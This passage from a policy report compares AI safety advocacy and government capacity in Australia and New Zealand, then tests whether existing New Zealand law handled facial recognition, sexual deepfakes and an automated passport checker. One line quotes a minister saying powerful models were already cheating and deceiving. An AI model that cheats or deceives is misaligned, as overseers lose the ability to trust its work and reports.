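The same department houses the Australian AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in November 2025. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) lists the institute's three tasks: testing new models, helping regulators and agencies respond to AI risks, and promoting Australia's interests in how the world develops and governs AI. The institute gives advice but cannot regulate. Its budget is just under A$30 million over four years.

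New Zealand has AISANZ's meetup and conference in Christchurch, a part-time organiser there, and a few researchers such as Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson. AISANZ also works in Australia, which allows some fairly direct comparisons. The Australian meetup and conference figures below come from a 2025 funding appeal by Yanni Kyriacos, AISANZ's director at the time. The calculations use populations of 28 million for Australia and 5.3 million for New Zealand.

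| Measure | Australia | Per million people | New Zealand | Per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named staff at groups that lobby on catastrophic AI risk | 4 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| People in AISANZ's meetups | 350 over nine months | 12.5 | 350 over six months | 66 |
| People at AISANZ's first conference | 55 | 2.0 | 13 after a month of ticket sales | 2.5 |
| Safety institute's average yearly budget | A$7.5 million | A$267,000 | No institute | 0 |

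Judged by turnout, New Zealand's community does not look small. Its meetup rate is five times Australia's, even if all six cities where Kyriacos ran meetups were Australian. He counted people who took part, whereas the Christchurch figure counts "active members", but the two rates would be about equal if only one in five of those members had ever come to an event. Four Australian civil society and industry groups contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). New Zealand's AI Forum also contributed, which gives New Zealand slightly more contributing groups per head.

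Petitions give mixed evidence. In September 2025, PauseAI Australia petitioned the federal parliament to require independent safety tests for frontier systems and to push for a treaty pausing their development. The petition was open for 30 days and, according to PauseAI, collected 168 signatures, or six per million Australians. New Zealand's open letter calling for AI regulation has more than 500 signatures, or about 94 per million New Zealanders, but it had much longer to collect them and is mainly about present harms. New Zealanders are therefore willing to sign demands about AI, but not necessarily demands about catastrophic risk.

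A second Australian petition, *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*, appears to reverse that result with 6,796 signatures. But PauseAI mentioned only 70 in its own log for February 2026, the month of the summit. The campaign ran alongside others in 14 countries, so the larger total may include people from abroad. Neither number is reliable enough for a comparison.

Australians have also made more formal submissions. Good Ancestors asked the Treasury for a safety institute in January 2025, PauseAI and three of its volunteers responded to an inquiry on data and digital technology that September, and AISANZ made recommendations to government inquiries on AI safety. In New Zealand, AISANZ still hoped to deliver one formal briefing to a body such as MBIE. Australian campaigners had more opportunities because their government kept asking for views on the subject. In New Zealand, the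 Law Commission's coming consultation covers only automated decisions by government.

Even after adjusting for population, New Zealand appears to have less paid lobbying and government expertise than Australia, though its audience for AI safety events is at least as large. An explanation therefore has to cover both why interested people have no professional advocate and why the government has not set up an institute. These two gaps may have different causes.

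### Population and critical mass

New Zealand has about a fifth of Australia's population, so it should have about a fifth as many lobbyists. Good Ancestors in Australia has four staff, equivalent to about three-quarters of one person in New Zealand, so the staffing gap after adjusting for population is about one job.

New Zealand could lack a group like Good Ancestors by chance, even if its people worried about AI catastrophe as much as Australians do. Australia has one such group. If these groups start independently and at the same rate per person in both countries, New Zealand would be expected to have 0.19 of one, which gives it an 83% chance of having none (e^−0.19). A rate based on a single organisation could easily be wrong, but even if the true rate were three times higher, the chance of having none would be 57%.

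Advocacy also depends on individuals. Greg Sadler, who runs Good Ancestors, spent 15 years in the Australian public service, where he worked on catastrophic risk and the COVID-19 response and served as a senior political adviser. Few people have that background and also want to work for a small charity, and there may be none in New Zealand, which has five million people.

A further claim is that a movement needs a critical mass of people within reach of one another before it can grow. In late 2025, Good Ancestors polled 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy, according to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026). The proportional number for New Zealand would be 26, spread over several cities. AISANZ's list of the academics, researchers and policy leads it most wanted at its conference had just over 15 names after six months of work. Australian specialists can also share an office.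 In his appeal for the Sydney AI Safety Hub, Kyriacos argued that working side by side lets people collaborate without planning to and gives the government something to fund.

PauseAI's attempt to start a New Zealand chapter fits this explanation. The global organisation invited people to an online meeting to discuss the idea, and Tavera, in *Pause AI New Zealand Meet-up*, told them they would need no expertise. Two people went, according to the event page. PauseAI Australia is also small, with 70 newsletter subscribers in January 2026, but a list that size can include a few people willing to run a stall. At the same rate per person, New Zealand would have 13 subscribers. The meeting is undated, so it may have taken place before the alarm of September 2026, and another one might now attract more people.

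Location probably makes the shortage worse. New Zealand's largest safety group is in Christchurch, about 300 km from Parliament in Wellington. PauseAI has a chapter in Canberra, Australia's capital, whose members meet politicians at book launches and town halls. No one in either country has tested whether this matters, but a volunteer with a job can attend a town hall across the city much more easily than one that requires a flight.

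New Zealand's small population does not explain why it has no AI safety institute, because having one is a government decision that does not depend on how many enthusiasts live in the country. Singapore has about six million people, and Weatherall puts its institute's budget at around A$11 million a year. That is about A$1.80 per person, compared with A$0.27 in Australia. At Australia's rate, New Zealand would spend A$1.4 million a year, less than 5% of what its Government Digital Delivery Agency costs.

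That money would not pay for a smaller version of the Australian institute, since testing a frontier model costs the same in any country. Australia's own institute may be too small. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that Britain's institute receives A$120 million a year, while Australia's had A$3.5 million for its first financial year. New Zealand's size is a good reason to share an institute or limit what one does, but Singapore's example suggests that it doesn't justify having no plan.

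### Foreign money and an Australian head office

Australian groups mostly lack ample domestic funding too, so dependence on overseas funders does not readily explain why New Zealand's advocacy is smaller. Good Ancestors complains that Australia's charity laws make fundraising hard, that the country lacks major philanthropy, and that most international funders concentrate on the United States or sometimes Britain and Europe. The British safety institute paid for Good Ancestors' research on new AI risks, and the American programme ACX Grants supported the group in 2025.

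AISANZ was just as vulnerable to losing its funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, paid Kyriacos to work full-time from May 2024. A year later, when the money was about to run out, Kyriacos, the only staff member, warned that AISANZ would have to rely entirely on volunteers without new funding. He asked for US$121,070 to continue for another 12 months, most of it for his salary.

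Australia does have one domestic advantage, the backing of the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the mining billionaires Andrew and Nicola Forrest. In May 2026 the foundation brought AI safety experts to Parliament House in Canberra. The deputy prime minister and two other ministers attended, according to the foundation's *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report*. New Zealand's safety community has no known backer of that size. The Australian government had created the institute before the meeting, so the meeting cannot explain why Australia got one first.

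PauseAI's Australian volunteers have staged protests, petitioned parliament and questioned ministers without paid staff. A New Zealand group could do the same with little money, so the lack of one also suggests a shortage of willing people more than a shortage of grants.

The location of AISANZ's management is a better explanation. Kyriacos said the group's long-term vision was to make Australia the Southern Hemisphere's hub for AI safety. His appeal describes the co-working space in Sydney, chapters in Melbourne and Brisbane, and meetings with Australian politicians, but mentions no activity specific to New Zealand. *AI Safety Australia and New Zealand*, Leong's page about AISANZ on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI alignment research), gives the group's location as Australia and lists local groups only in Sydney and Melbourne.

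With only one paid director, it made sense for AISANZ to spend most of its time on Australia, where most of the people and politicians are. But a proportional share would have given New Zealand about one day a week, and the appeal describes nothing close to that. The Christchurch meetup later grew to hundreds of members within six months of AISANZ putting someone there, so there may already have been an audience that lacked an organiser. The documents clearly show where AISANZ put its effort, but the claim that an independent New Zealand group would otherwise have formed is an inference. An Australian organisation with "New Zealand" in its name could have discouraged a local group, or it could equally have been the only reason anything happened.

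### Politicians who follow the subject

Several Australian politicians follow AI safety closely enough to argue about its budget. At a senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked the industry minister, Tim Ayres, why the AI Safety Institute would get so much less than its peers. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, argued in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026) for A$100 million a year, more than 13 times the current average, and pointed out that the federal budget is A$735 billion. Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, told the July forum that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way".

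Australia's parliament also has a joint committee on AI, which questioned the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote that the committee should have asked harder questions. When Walsh later appeared before the committee, the deputy chair demanded to know why he had not supplied any, according to *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026). The exchange was awkward, but Walsh and the politicians both wanted to put pressure on an AI company.

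The evidence from New Zealand is much thinner. It comes mainly from the interview in which Tom Barraclough of the Brainbox Institute could not name an MP who could keep up with AI. He knows the field, but he is one person, and he was talking about understanding of AI in general. New Zealand has enough politicians. Its new Parliament has 130 members, about 25 per million people, compared with eight per million in Australia's federal parliament.

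Political interest may also result from advocacy. PauseAI says its volunteers' emails and a question at a public meeting led five Australian politicians to sign a statement against building superintelligence until it is safe. Kyriacos emailed 21 politicians' offices as a test and got four meetings. Good Ancestors reports about ten times as many meetings with elected officials as a year earlier. All three have an interest in claiming success, but each describes politicians who became involved after someone contacted them. New Zealand's MPs might respond the same way. AISANZ describes them as accessible and Parliament as quick to act, citing the ban on military-style weapons after the 2019 Christchurch attacks.

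Differences between the two countries' electoral systems may contribute. Pocock and Chaney are independents, so they can build a reputation on a subject the large parties neglect. New Zealand's proportional system hardly ever elects independents. This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from only two people, and Charlton belongs to the governing party.

### Adopters and promises

New Zealand's government sees the country as an adopter of AI, so it is likely to treat dangerous models as a matter for the countries that build them. This explains fairly well why New Zealand has no AI safety institute. National explicitly rejected a safety agency, and Penny Simmonds wanted the country to be "fast followers". Albanese, by contrast, called Australia "a first mover in this space".

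But Australia also relies on frontier models from abroad and, like New Zealand, wants to host data centres. Its policy has been less consistent than Albanese's remark suggests. Dudley-Nicholson reports that the institute replaced an advisory body announced by the government in 2024 that was expected to develop mandatory guardrails, so creating the institute also delayed binding rules. A country that imports its AI can choose either policy, so the adopter view describes New Zealand's choice without fully explaining it.

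Officials in Wellington follow Australian work on safety. Kate Conroy, who leads the Australian institute, developed a model called "Iterative Unleashing", which New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation adopted in its February 2026 AI guidance, according to her profile from ASPI, an Australian think tank. A government has less reason to fund its own institute when it can use the work of a neighbour's.

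The adopter view also cannot explain why citizens do not campaign. When a government ignores a risk, campaigners usually take that as a reason to start. AISANZ wrote in its Manifund request that it wanted to turn New Zealand from an "AI adopter" into an "AI safety contributor", so it had the official position to argue against.

Another explanation is that Australian campaigners could hold ministers to a promise. In May 2024 Australia signed the Seoul Declaration, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes as a commitment among countries to advance the science of AI safety. Setting up an AI safety institute is an obvious way to keep that commitment. New Zealand took part in the same summit, but its ministers never promised to set up an institute, so local campaigners had less to hold them to.

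Australia's promise at Seoul probably did not start the Australian movement, because AISANZ and Good Ancestors had already run two grassroots campaigns together between 2021 and 2023, before Australia signed anything there. The promise could still have helped later, when Good Ancestors asked for an institute. But its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) made an economic and strategic case that safer AI would speed up adoption and give Australia a share of a growing market in testing and assurance. New Zealand campaigners could make the same argument to their own ministers, who are just as keen on adoption.

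### What the experts work on

New Zealand's best-known AI academics campaign mainly on present harms. In August 2026, after the summer's run of incidents with AI agents had begun, Andrew Lensen gave deepfakes, medical rights, misinformation, democracy, intellectual property and data sovereignty as examples of what regulation should cover (The Spinoff, *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?*, 2026). In April he and three colleagues had proposed an international effort modelled on the Christchurch Call, the agreement against online extremism that New Zealand led after the 2019 attacks (Lensen, Plaut and colleagues, *Could NZ's next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?*, 2026). They started from ordinary people's growing use of AI and growing unease about it.

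These documents show what the academics say in public, but not that they crowd out anyone else. That would require journalists and ministers to treat present harms as the whole subject, and would-be campaigners on catastrophic risk to give up or change topic. By September 2026 Lensen wanted a national institute to deal with existential harms too, so he is more of a potential ally than a rival.

Australian academics also often discuss present harms. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor who helped organise the first AI Safety Forum, wrote in an article on the institute that AI was already harming Australians through apps that undress people in photographs, scams, and chatbots that isolate teenagers. Walsh told ABC News (2026) that the institute would have to choose its focus carefully with so little money, while other experts wanted it to concentrate on frontier models. Conroy plans to cover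 both present harms and frontier models. But unlike New Zealand, Australia has a second group of academics who specialise in advanced AI. According to Gradient Institute, speakers at the first forum included Marcus Hutter, known for his mathematical theory of general intelligence, and Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies AI. The national science agency, CSIRO, is working with the institute on alignment. AISANZ found no organised alignment group at any New Zealand university.

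New Zealand's catastrophe specialists mostly work on risks other than AI. In 2020, Boyd and Wilson had the country's most developed case for preparing for AI disasters, but they then turned to feeding the population after a nuclear war. They had good reason to, because an island nation with a lot of farmland can do much more about its food supply than about AI labs in San Francisco. Australia's Good Ancestors also covers pandemics and other disasters, but chose to give AI four-fifths of its effort.

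So few people are involved that what one or two researchers choose to work on matters. If two researchers in New Zealand moved to AI full-time, the country would have 0.38 specialists per million people, compared with 0.14 per million for Good Ancestors' staff in Australia. Boyd and Wilson's publications show what they work on, but it is a guess whether they would lobby on AI if they had the money.

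### Specialists who leave

Emigration could explain the gap. Frontier laboratories and large safety organisations are in places like San Francisco and London, they pay well, and many New Zealanders move abroad anyway. If it does, a larger share of New Zealanders than of Australians should work in safety jobs overseas.

No one seems to have counted the people who have left New Zealand for AI safety work. The closest evidence is AISANZ's hope that its conference would move master's and doctoral students into AI safety jobs in Asia and Oceania. That indicates a lack of openings in New Zealand, but it is a future aim rather than a record of departures. AISANZ's Australian programmes also move Australians into such jobs. Kyriacos gave about 45 careers advice calls in ten months and put local job seekers in touch with overseas employers, so some of the people he helped probably left too. Emigration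 would explain the difference between the countries only if New Zealand loses a larger share of its AI safety people.

### Ranking the explanations

The table puts the best-supported explanation first. The order is a judgement, and the middle places are close.

| Explanation | What it rests on | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Population and critical mass | Arithmetic for the missing lobby group; inference for critical mass | A count of safety groups in other countries of about five million, such as Ireland, Norway and Finland |
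| An organisation run from Australia | AISANZ's own plans and appeals; inference about what would have formed without it | AISANZ's spending and staff time in each country, year by year |
| The official adopter view | Government documents and ministers' statements; explains the missing institute only | Officials' advice to ministers on a safety institute, through the Official Information Act |
| Few interested politicians | Many documents for Australia, one interview for New Zealand | Parliamentary questions on frontier AI, before and after advocates met the members who asked them |
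| Academics focused on present harms | Published statements; inference that they crowd out other concerns | A survey asking AI academics which risks they fear and which they campaign on |
| Catastrophe researchers on other risks | Their publications; inference about what they would otherwise do | Their grant applications on AI, and the funders' replies |
| No promise to hold ministers to | One declaration; the dates count against it | How often Australian submissions and ministers cited the Seoul Declaration |
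| Dependence on overseas funders | Grant appeals, which show the same dependence in Australia | Applications and rejections by country at the main funders |
| Emigration of specialists | Inference, with almost no direct evidence | Where New Zealand graduates of AI safety training programmes now live |

The funders' records would be especially useful for distinguishing a shortage of money from a shortage of people, which look alike from outside. Lack of money would rank much higher among the explanations if funders had rejected many good applications from New Zealanders, whereas the shortage would be of people if hardly anyone had applied.

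A funder could also test this by hiring an advocate. A budget the size of Kyriacos's in 2025 (US$121,070) would pay for one full-time advocate in Wellington for a year, which would more than match Good Ancestors' staffing per head of population. If MPs began asking about frontier AI after meeting the advocate, the lack of one would have been a large part of the problem. If they took the meetings but did nothing afterwards, the adopter view would look like the stronger obstacle.

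## Is existing law enough, and do lighter rules raise the use of AI?

Ministers and the signatories of the 2025 open letter disagree about whether existing law is enough. Many critics also think lighter rules reduce the use of AI, rather than raising it as ministers expect. One way to check the law is to look at whether, in real cases, it prevented the harm, gave the victim a remedy or did neither.

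### Facial recognition in supermarkets

The best-documented case is a facial recognition trial by Foodstuffs North Island, whose brands include Pak'nSave and New World. Its cameras scanned the face of everyone who entered a store, and software compared each face with a watchlist of people who had caused trouble there. The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, had recommended a trial. He monitored it and opened a formal inquiry in April 2024, according to the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*. He wanted to know whether the system complied with the Privacy Act, and whether it reduced serious crime more than less intrusive measures would.

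The trial ran in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) reports 225,972,004 scans, including repeat scans of the same people, and says the system deleted 99.999% of the scans within a minute. The system raised 1,742 alerts, or about one for every 130,000 scans. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts as matches, leaving nearly a third unconfirmed.

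Two trained staff members had to verify each match before anyone acted on it. Staff still approached the wrong person nine times, and in two of those cases they asked the shopper to leave, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025). The inquiry attributed all nine mistakes to human error. This slightly understates the software's role, because staff would not have been looking for anyone without an alert. MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial* (2025) reports that Foodstuffs raised the score needed for a match from 90% to 92.5% after two people came to harm.

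Webster found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. He thought it was highly intrusive because the cameras captured every visitor, but that the safeguards reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level. Stores could put people on a watchlist only for seriously harmful behaviour such as violence. They could not add anyone under 18 or anyone they thought vulnerable, share their lists with other stores, or let anyone use the images as training data.

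The benefits are harder to measure. RNZ's *Facial recognition technology reduces serious harm in supermarkets by 16%* (2024) reported that Scarlatti, an independent analytics firm, found that facial recognition reduced serious harmful behaviour by about 16% and prevented about 100 incidents. Those two numbers imply that the 25 stores would otherwise have had roughly 600 serious incidents in seven months. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* had objected to an earlier company claim that the cameras had prevented 130 cases of assault and abuse in six months. Foodstuffs had reported only 130 such incidents across all 320 of its North Island stores in an earlier six-month period. The trial stores may have had more crime than most, recorded it more carefully or used a wider definition. The 16% drop is still the better estimate, but it depends on how consistently staff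 recorded incidents.

Webster also warned that developers overseas had built the software without enough training data from New Zealand's population, so he could not be confident that it was fair to Māori and Pacific people. Nine misidentifications are too few to show whether the software was fair. He expected Foodstuffs to monitor how skin tone affected accuracy and how staff responded to alerts.

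This is the government's best example of existing law being enough, because a general privacy statute applied to a new technology and a regulator shaped its use before it spread. But the Act alone did not achieve that. Webster had to suggest a trial, a large company had to agree to it, and his office had to spend more than a year on one retailer. The office could hardly do the same for every shop that buys the software, since the contents page of the Privacy Commissioner's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025) has the heading "Our funding continues to be limited".

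The remedy for people whom staff wrongly accused was much slower. A woman whom staff had wrongly thrown out of a Rotorua supermarket took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal in December 2024, claiming that the technology was discriminatory. Existing law allowed her to bring a claim, but doing so is a lot of work for an ordinary shopper.

### What the biometrics code added

Webster's finding applied only to the Foodstuffs trial and the safeguards used in it. For other organisations, his office was developing the Biometric Processing Privacy Code, which covers photographs of faces used in facial recognition. The code took effect on 3 November 2025 and gave organisations already using biometrics until August 2026 to comply. A shop must now assess whether scanning its customers is proportionate before it starts, even if the Commissioner is not investigating it.

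Both sides can cite the code in support of their position. The Commissioner issued it under the existing Privacy Act, so Parliament did not need to pass anything, which is close to the method Judith Collins preferred in 2024. But the code is also a binding rule about a particular risky technology that applies before anyone gets hurt, and supporters of a risk-based law want rules like that for other uses of AI. The Commissioner had concluded that the Act's general principles were not specific enough by themselves.

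The Privacy Commissioner's codes cover only personal information, so they don't reach every use of AI. For example, they could not stop three thermostat makers from using the same software to set their prices. Enforcement is also weak because the Privacy Act does not provide for civil financial penalties.

Some retailers began using facial recognition before full official guidance was ready. In late September 2026 the Privacy Commissioner's *How retailers can protect personal information* (2026) said that fuller guidance on the technology for retailers was still in development, with no release date. By June the hardware chain Bunnings was already using it in 32 North Island stores, according to Local Matters' *Facial recognition rollout reaches Mangawhai* (2026). In December Woolworths confirmed a trial in two Auckland supermarkets, citing a 360% rise in incidents involving weapons over four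 years, News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026) reported.

The inquiry has still influenced what retailers do. Foodstuffs South Island later trialled facial recognition in three Christchurch supermarkets and published its privacy assessment. The company considered teenagers the worst repeat offenders but left them out of the trial, according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*.

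### Sexual deepfakes

The law has done much worse with sexual deepfakes. Between June and October 2024, a 19-year-old man took photographs from four young women's social media accounts and used apps to make explicit images of them. He sent the images to the women's friends and families and posted them online. In May 2026 a judge sentenced him to 24 months' intensive supervision. *First NZ sentencing for creating, sharing deepfake porn images* (Higgins, 2026) described the case as the country's first prosecution of this kind.

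Police charged him under the Harmful Digital Communications Act with posting images with intent to cause harm. Intent is hard to prove, because an offender can say he meant the pictures as a joke or did not expect anyone to take them seriously. The father of one victim, Summer Murphy, happened to be an IT expert and tracked the man down, and the family obtained a confession that showed intent. Higgins reported that police could not have prosecuted without the confession.

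Existing law therefore gave these four women a remedy, but it took about 19 months from the last offence and depended on a relative with unusual skills. Nobody knows how many other victims got no remedy, because police have no offence code for deepfakes and do not count the cases (RNZ, 2025). Complaints give some idea of the trend. Netsafe (2026), the online safety organisation that handles complaints under the Act, told Parliament that those about deepfakes and other synthetic media had more than doubled in a year. One was about a student who made intimate images of classmates.

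Existing law leaves a narrow gap. Since 2022 it has been an offence to post an "intimate visual recording" of someone without their consent, and prosecutors do not have to prove intent to harm. But the definition was written with real recordings in mind, so it is easier to convict someone for posting a real nude photograph of a former partner than for posting a convincing fake.

Laura McClure's *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* would fix this by extending the definition of "intimate visual recording" in the Crimes Act and the Harmful Digital Communications Act to images that someone has "created, synthesised, or altered". The existing offences would then apply to deepfakes.

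Even a change this small raised drafting problems. The bill covers images altered "without the knowledge or consent" of the person they depict. Netsafe pointed out a defendant might escape liability if the victim had agreed to the original photograph but not to the fake. The New Zealand Law Society's *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* asked for a clearer test of whom an image "appears to" show, and raised the question of satire and political speech. A parliamentary committee can deal with problems like these, which is one reason to prefer narrow bills.

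The bill then ran out of time. Every party supported its first reading in May 2026, and the committee was due to report on 19 November, according to New Zealand Parliament's *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026). But Parliament dissolved on 1 October, and unfinished bills lapse when that happens, according to News Wire's *Nine sitting days left and about 100 bills still waiting in Parliament* (2026). News Wire's *Parliament rises for the 2026 election with 60 bills unfinished* (2026) reported that more than 60 bills would lapse, including 25 in select committees. It did not name McClure's bill, but a bill still in committee would have lapsed too, although News Wire still described it as before a committee in late October.

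The new Parliament can vote to take up a lapsed bill where the last Parliament left off. This bill should have enough support, since Labour also promised to ban sexual deepfakes made without consent. But the delay goes back to 2021, when Netsafe and another charity, YouthLaw Aotearoa, warned Parliament about this gap. Parliament changed the law on intimate images the next year without explicitly covering deepfakes.

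Supporters of a light touch can fairly reply that the proposed remedy was not an AI Act. Netsafe praised the bill for building on an established framework and called it "technology-neutral law reform". The case is good evidence that existing law needed changing, but not that it needed replacing.

The bill would also leave much of the problem in place. It removes the need to prove intent, but a victim still has to find out who made the images, and few have a father who can do it. Most victims first want the images taken down. The Privacy Commissioner (2026) told the committee that a website can protect itself from liability by passing a complaint to the person who posted the image. The site must remove the post within 48 hours if that person does not reply, but it can leave the post up without losing its protection if they do.

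The Privacy Act is not much help either. It mostly exempts individuals acting in their personal lives, unless their conduct would be highly offensive, and it gives victims no right to have material erased. Its complaints process favours conciliation, which could mean asking a teenager to negotiate with the person who made pornography of her. The Commissioner's office told the committee that the Act needed amending and could not deal with deepfakes on its own.

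In *NZ is criminalising sexualised deepfakes* (The Conversation, 2026), Cassandra Mudgway supported the bill but argued that New Zealand should also ban apps made to create such images, and consider safety requirements for image generators and duties for app stores. The strongest argument from the deepfake cases for an AI-specific law is that a rule for the app could prevent many users from making the images, whereas a criminal offence punishes one user afterwards. Such a rule would be hard to enforce against a small foreign developer, but Apple and Google could remove its app from their stores.

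McClure seems to accept part of this. She called her bill a "first step" and encouraged MPs to consider a wider revamp of the law and possible regulation of AI, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Deepfake bill 'first step' in AI regulation* (2026).

### A rejected passport photograph

Government decisions raise a different problem, because people often cannot tell when software has made a mistake. Richard Lee, a New Zealander of Asian descent, was a rare exception. In December 2016 he uploaded a photograph to renew his passport, and the automated checker rejected it because it wrongly classified his eyes as closed. Lee contacted the Department of Internal Affairs, supplied another photograph and got his passport.

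He did not need any law, new or existing, because the error was obvious, the consequences were minor and he could reach someone with the authority to correct it. The light-touch approach works well enough for decisions like this. If the department had refused to help, he could still have turned to the Human Rights Act.

Now suppose that a welfare agency's software ranks Lee's benefit claim as suspicious, and an investigator takes three months to clear him. He would not see the ranking or know whether people like him received high scores more often. Even if he asked for reasons under the Official Information Act, an explanation of his own case would not show a pattern across thousands of others. The passport case supports the government's position only on visible errors. The registers and audits that critics propose are much more useful for hidden ones.

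| Case | What existing law did | What supports the government | What supports its critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket facial recognition | Prevented some misuse, with a slow route to a remedy for mistakes | The Privacy Act covered a new technology | The regulator added a binding code |
| Sexual deepfakes | Provided a remedy in one case after a confession, and missed others | Changing a definition would close the main gap | The gap stayed open for years after Netsafe's warning, and the bill does not regulate apps |
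| Passport photograph | Was not needed, because an official fixed the error | A human alternative was enough | The victim could see the error, which is often not so |

These cases do not support a strong version of either position. Existing law worked best where a regulator could make specific rules and the company was willing to cooperate, and it failed where offenders were anonymous and Parliament was slow. Three cases are too few to estimate how often the law succeeds, and they leave out any harms that nobody noticed.

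### Two explanations for slow adoption

Both sides of the argument over uptake want businesses to use AI more, or at least to use it well. The government thinks uncertainty about the rules deters them. For example, a clinic that wants software to summarise patients' notes may wait because it doesn't know how privacy law applies, or whether Parliament will change it next year. In the government's view, a promise to add few rules makes the investment less risky.

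Critics think the obstacle is trust. Even if the clinic buys the software, patients who fear that it will leak or garble their records might refuse to let the doctor use it. Critics expect binding rules to reassure these patients, so the clinic would use the software more. James Shaw argued for the Algorithm Charter on similar grounds.

Both explanations could be true, since the clinic might face both problems. They lead to different policies only if one problem is much larger than the other, or if a rule that reduces one makes the other worse.

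There is little direct evidence for the government's view that lighter rules raise the use of AI. The Xero survey that Collins cited is ambiguous, and many of the non-users described in MBIE's own strategy mainly blamed a lack of expertise. Regulatory uncertainty may still be a serious secondary concern, but removing it would not give non-users the expertise they lack.

### High use and low trust

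The main evidence on trust comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, including about 1,000 New Zealanders. The researchers defined trust as willingness to rely on an AI system's output and to share information with it. Only about a third of New Zealanders were willing to trust AI by this measure, one of the lowest shares of any country surveyed. About four in five thought AI needed regulation.

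InternetNZ, the non-profit that manages the .nz domain, reported in 2026 that nearly eight in ten New Zealanders had used AI in the past year. This is a broad measure of use, because it counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who works with one all day.

Microsoft's estimate is lower, at about 40% of working-age New Zealanders using generative AI in the second half of 2025, but that is still the seventh-highest share in the world. Microsoft took usage data from devices running its own software and adjusted for differences in things like internet access and the kinds of devices people own. Unlike a survey, this doesn't rely on people remembering what they used, but errors in the adjustments could easily move a country a few places up or down the ranking.

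The 80% and 40% figures don't really conflict because they cover different people, periods and kinds of AI. By either measure, AI use is common in New Zealand, which counts against both explanations.

Low trust does not seem to keep people away from AI, since one of the least trusting countries is also one of the heaviest users. Critics could plausibly reply that distrust limits what people use AI for. Someone may let a chatbot plan a holiday but not see their medical file. National totals cannot be used to test this because they do not separate trivial uses from important ones. Heavy use might even cause distrust, as people find out how often a chatbot is wrong.

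AI use grew a lot while ministers were still complaining about uncertain rules, which suggests that the uncertainty was not a powerful deterrent. The government could reasonably reply that it may still deter companies, which take legal advice before adopting AI, unlike individuals opening ChatGPT. The survey of office workers cited by Microsoft and Accenture fits this reply, because most staff were already using their own AI tools while their employers hesitated.

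Employers might have hesitated because of the law, but they could also have been worried about cost, security or whether the tools worked. The survey still poses a problem for a strategy that measures success by adoption. A national total of AI use includes staff pasting customers' details into a free chatbot, although their firm has no contract with the supplier and may not know about it. Clear rules could reduce that kind of use and still leave the country better off.

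### Why country rankings do not settle it

Each side could find support in Microsoft's ranking. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore came first and second, and neither has a general AI law like the EU's. Ireland, France and Spain, which are subject to the AI Act, finished just above New Zealand. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law and is home to most of the leading developers, but it came 24th, at about 28%.

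This is only mild evidence against the idea that an AI law quickly and sharply reduces adoption, partly because most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems had not yet started in 2025. People in Ireland were using chatbots under a strict law that was mostly not yet enforced. Countries also differ in income, age, language and the share of people who work in offices, all of which affect how useful a chatbot is. High AI use could also lead governments to regulate it.

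The trust survey has the same limitation. People in emerging economies tended to trust AI more and use it more than people in rich countries. This link between trust and use is consistent with the critics' argument, but protective rules are unlikely to explain the higher trust, because emerging economies generally did not have stricter AI laws than Europe. Younger populations and faster-growing economies might explain both the trust and the use.

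### Evidence that would help

Changes within one country are more informative because they hold many of those differences constant. New Zealand's biometrics code is the closest example so far. It introduced binding rules for facial recognition in November 2025, and Bunnings and Woolworths used the technology in the following year, so the rules did not stop these large retailers. The rules may even have helped, since companies could see from the inquiry and the code what an acceptable system looked like. RNZ reported in June 2025 that Retail NZ's chief executive said a number of retailers were looking into facial recognition after watching the Foodstuffs trial.

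But rising violence gave shops a strong reason to buy cameras regardless of the law, and more might have done so without the code. The example is also weak evidence about trust, because shoppers did not choose the technology. Many people have few supermarkets nearby, so they may have to shop at one with cameras even if they dislike them.

A better study would compare the same firms' use of biometrics with their use of other AI tools, before and after the code took effect. If use of biometrics fell behind, the code probably discouraged it. If it kept pace or grew faster, that would weaken the government's case against binding rules, at least for firms large enough to have lawyers. Researchers would also need figures from small firms, since a fixed legal cost matters much more to a corner shop than to Woolworths.

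The government could also take a group of firms that have postponed an AI project, give a randomly chosen half of them free legal advice on how current law applies, and count how many projects go ahead in each half. If the advice made a large difference, legal uncertainty was holding firms back, which would be a reason to make the rules clearer, though not necessarily lighter. To test whether lighter rules raise adoption, the government could require safeguards from some randomly chosen recipients of a grant scheme, such as Labour's proposed fund for small firms, and see whether they adopt AI more slowly than the others.

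Trust in AI needs to be tested by what people do, because many who say in surveys that they distrust AI use it anyway. A bank or government agency could offer an AI service to two similar groups of customers and give only one group an enforceable right to have a person review the result. If more people in that group used the service, and used it for things that mattered to them, that would be the first solid evidence in New Zealand for the critics' explanation.

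## Can a small country reduce the risks of frontier AI?

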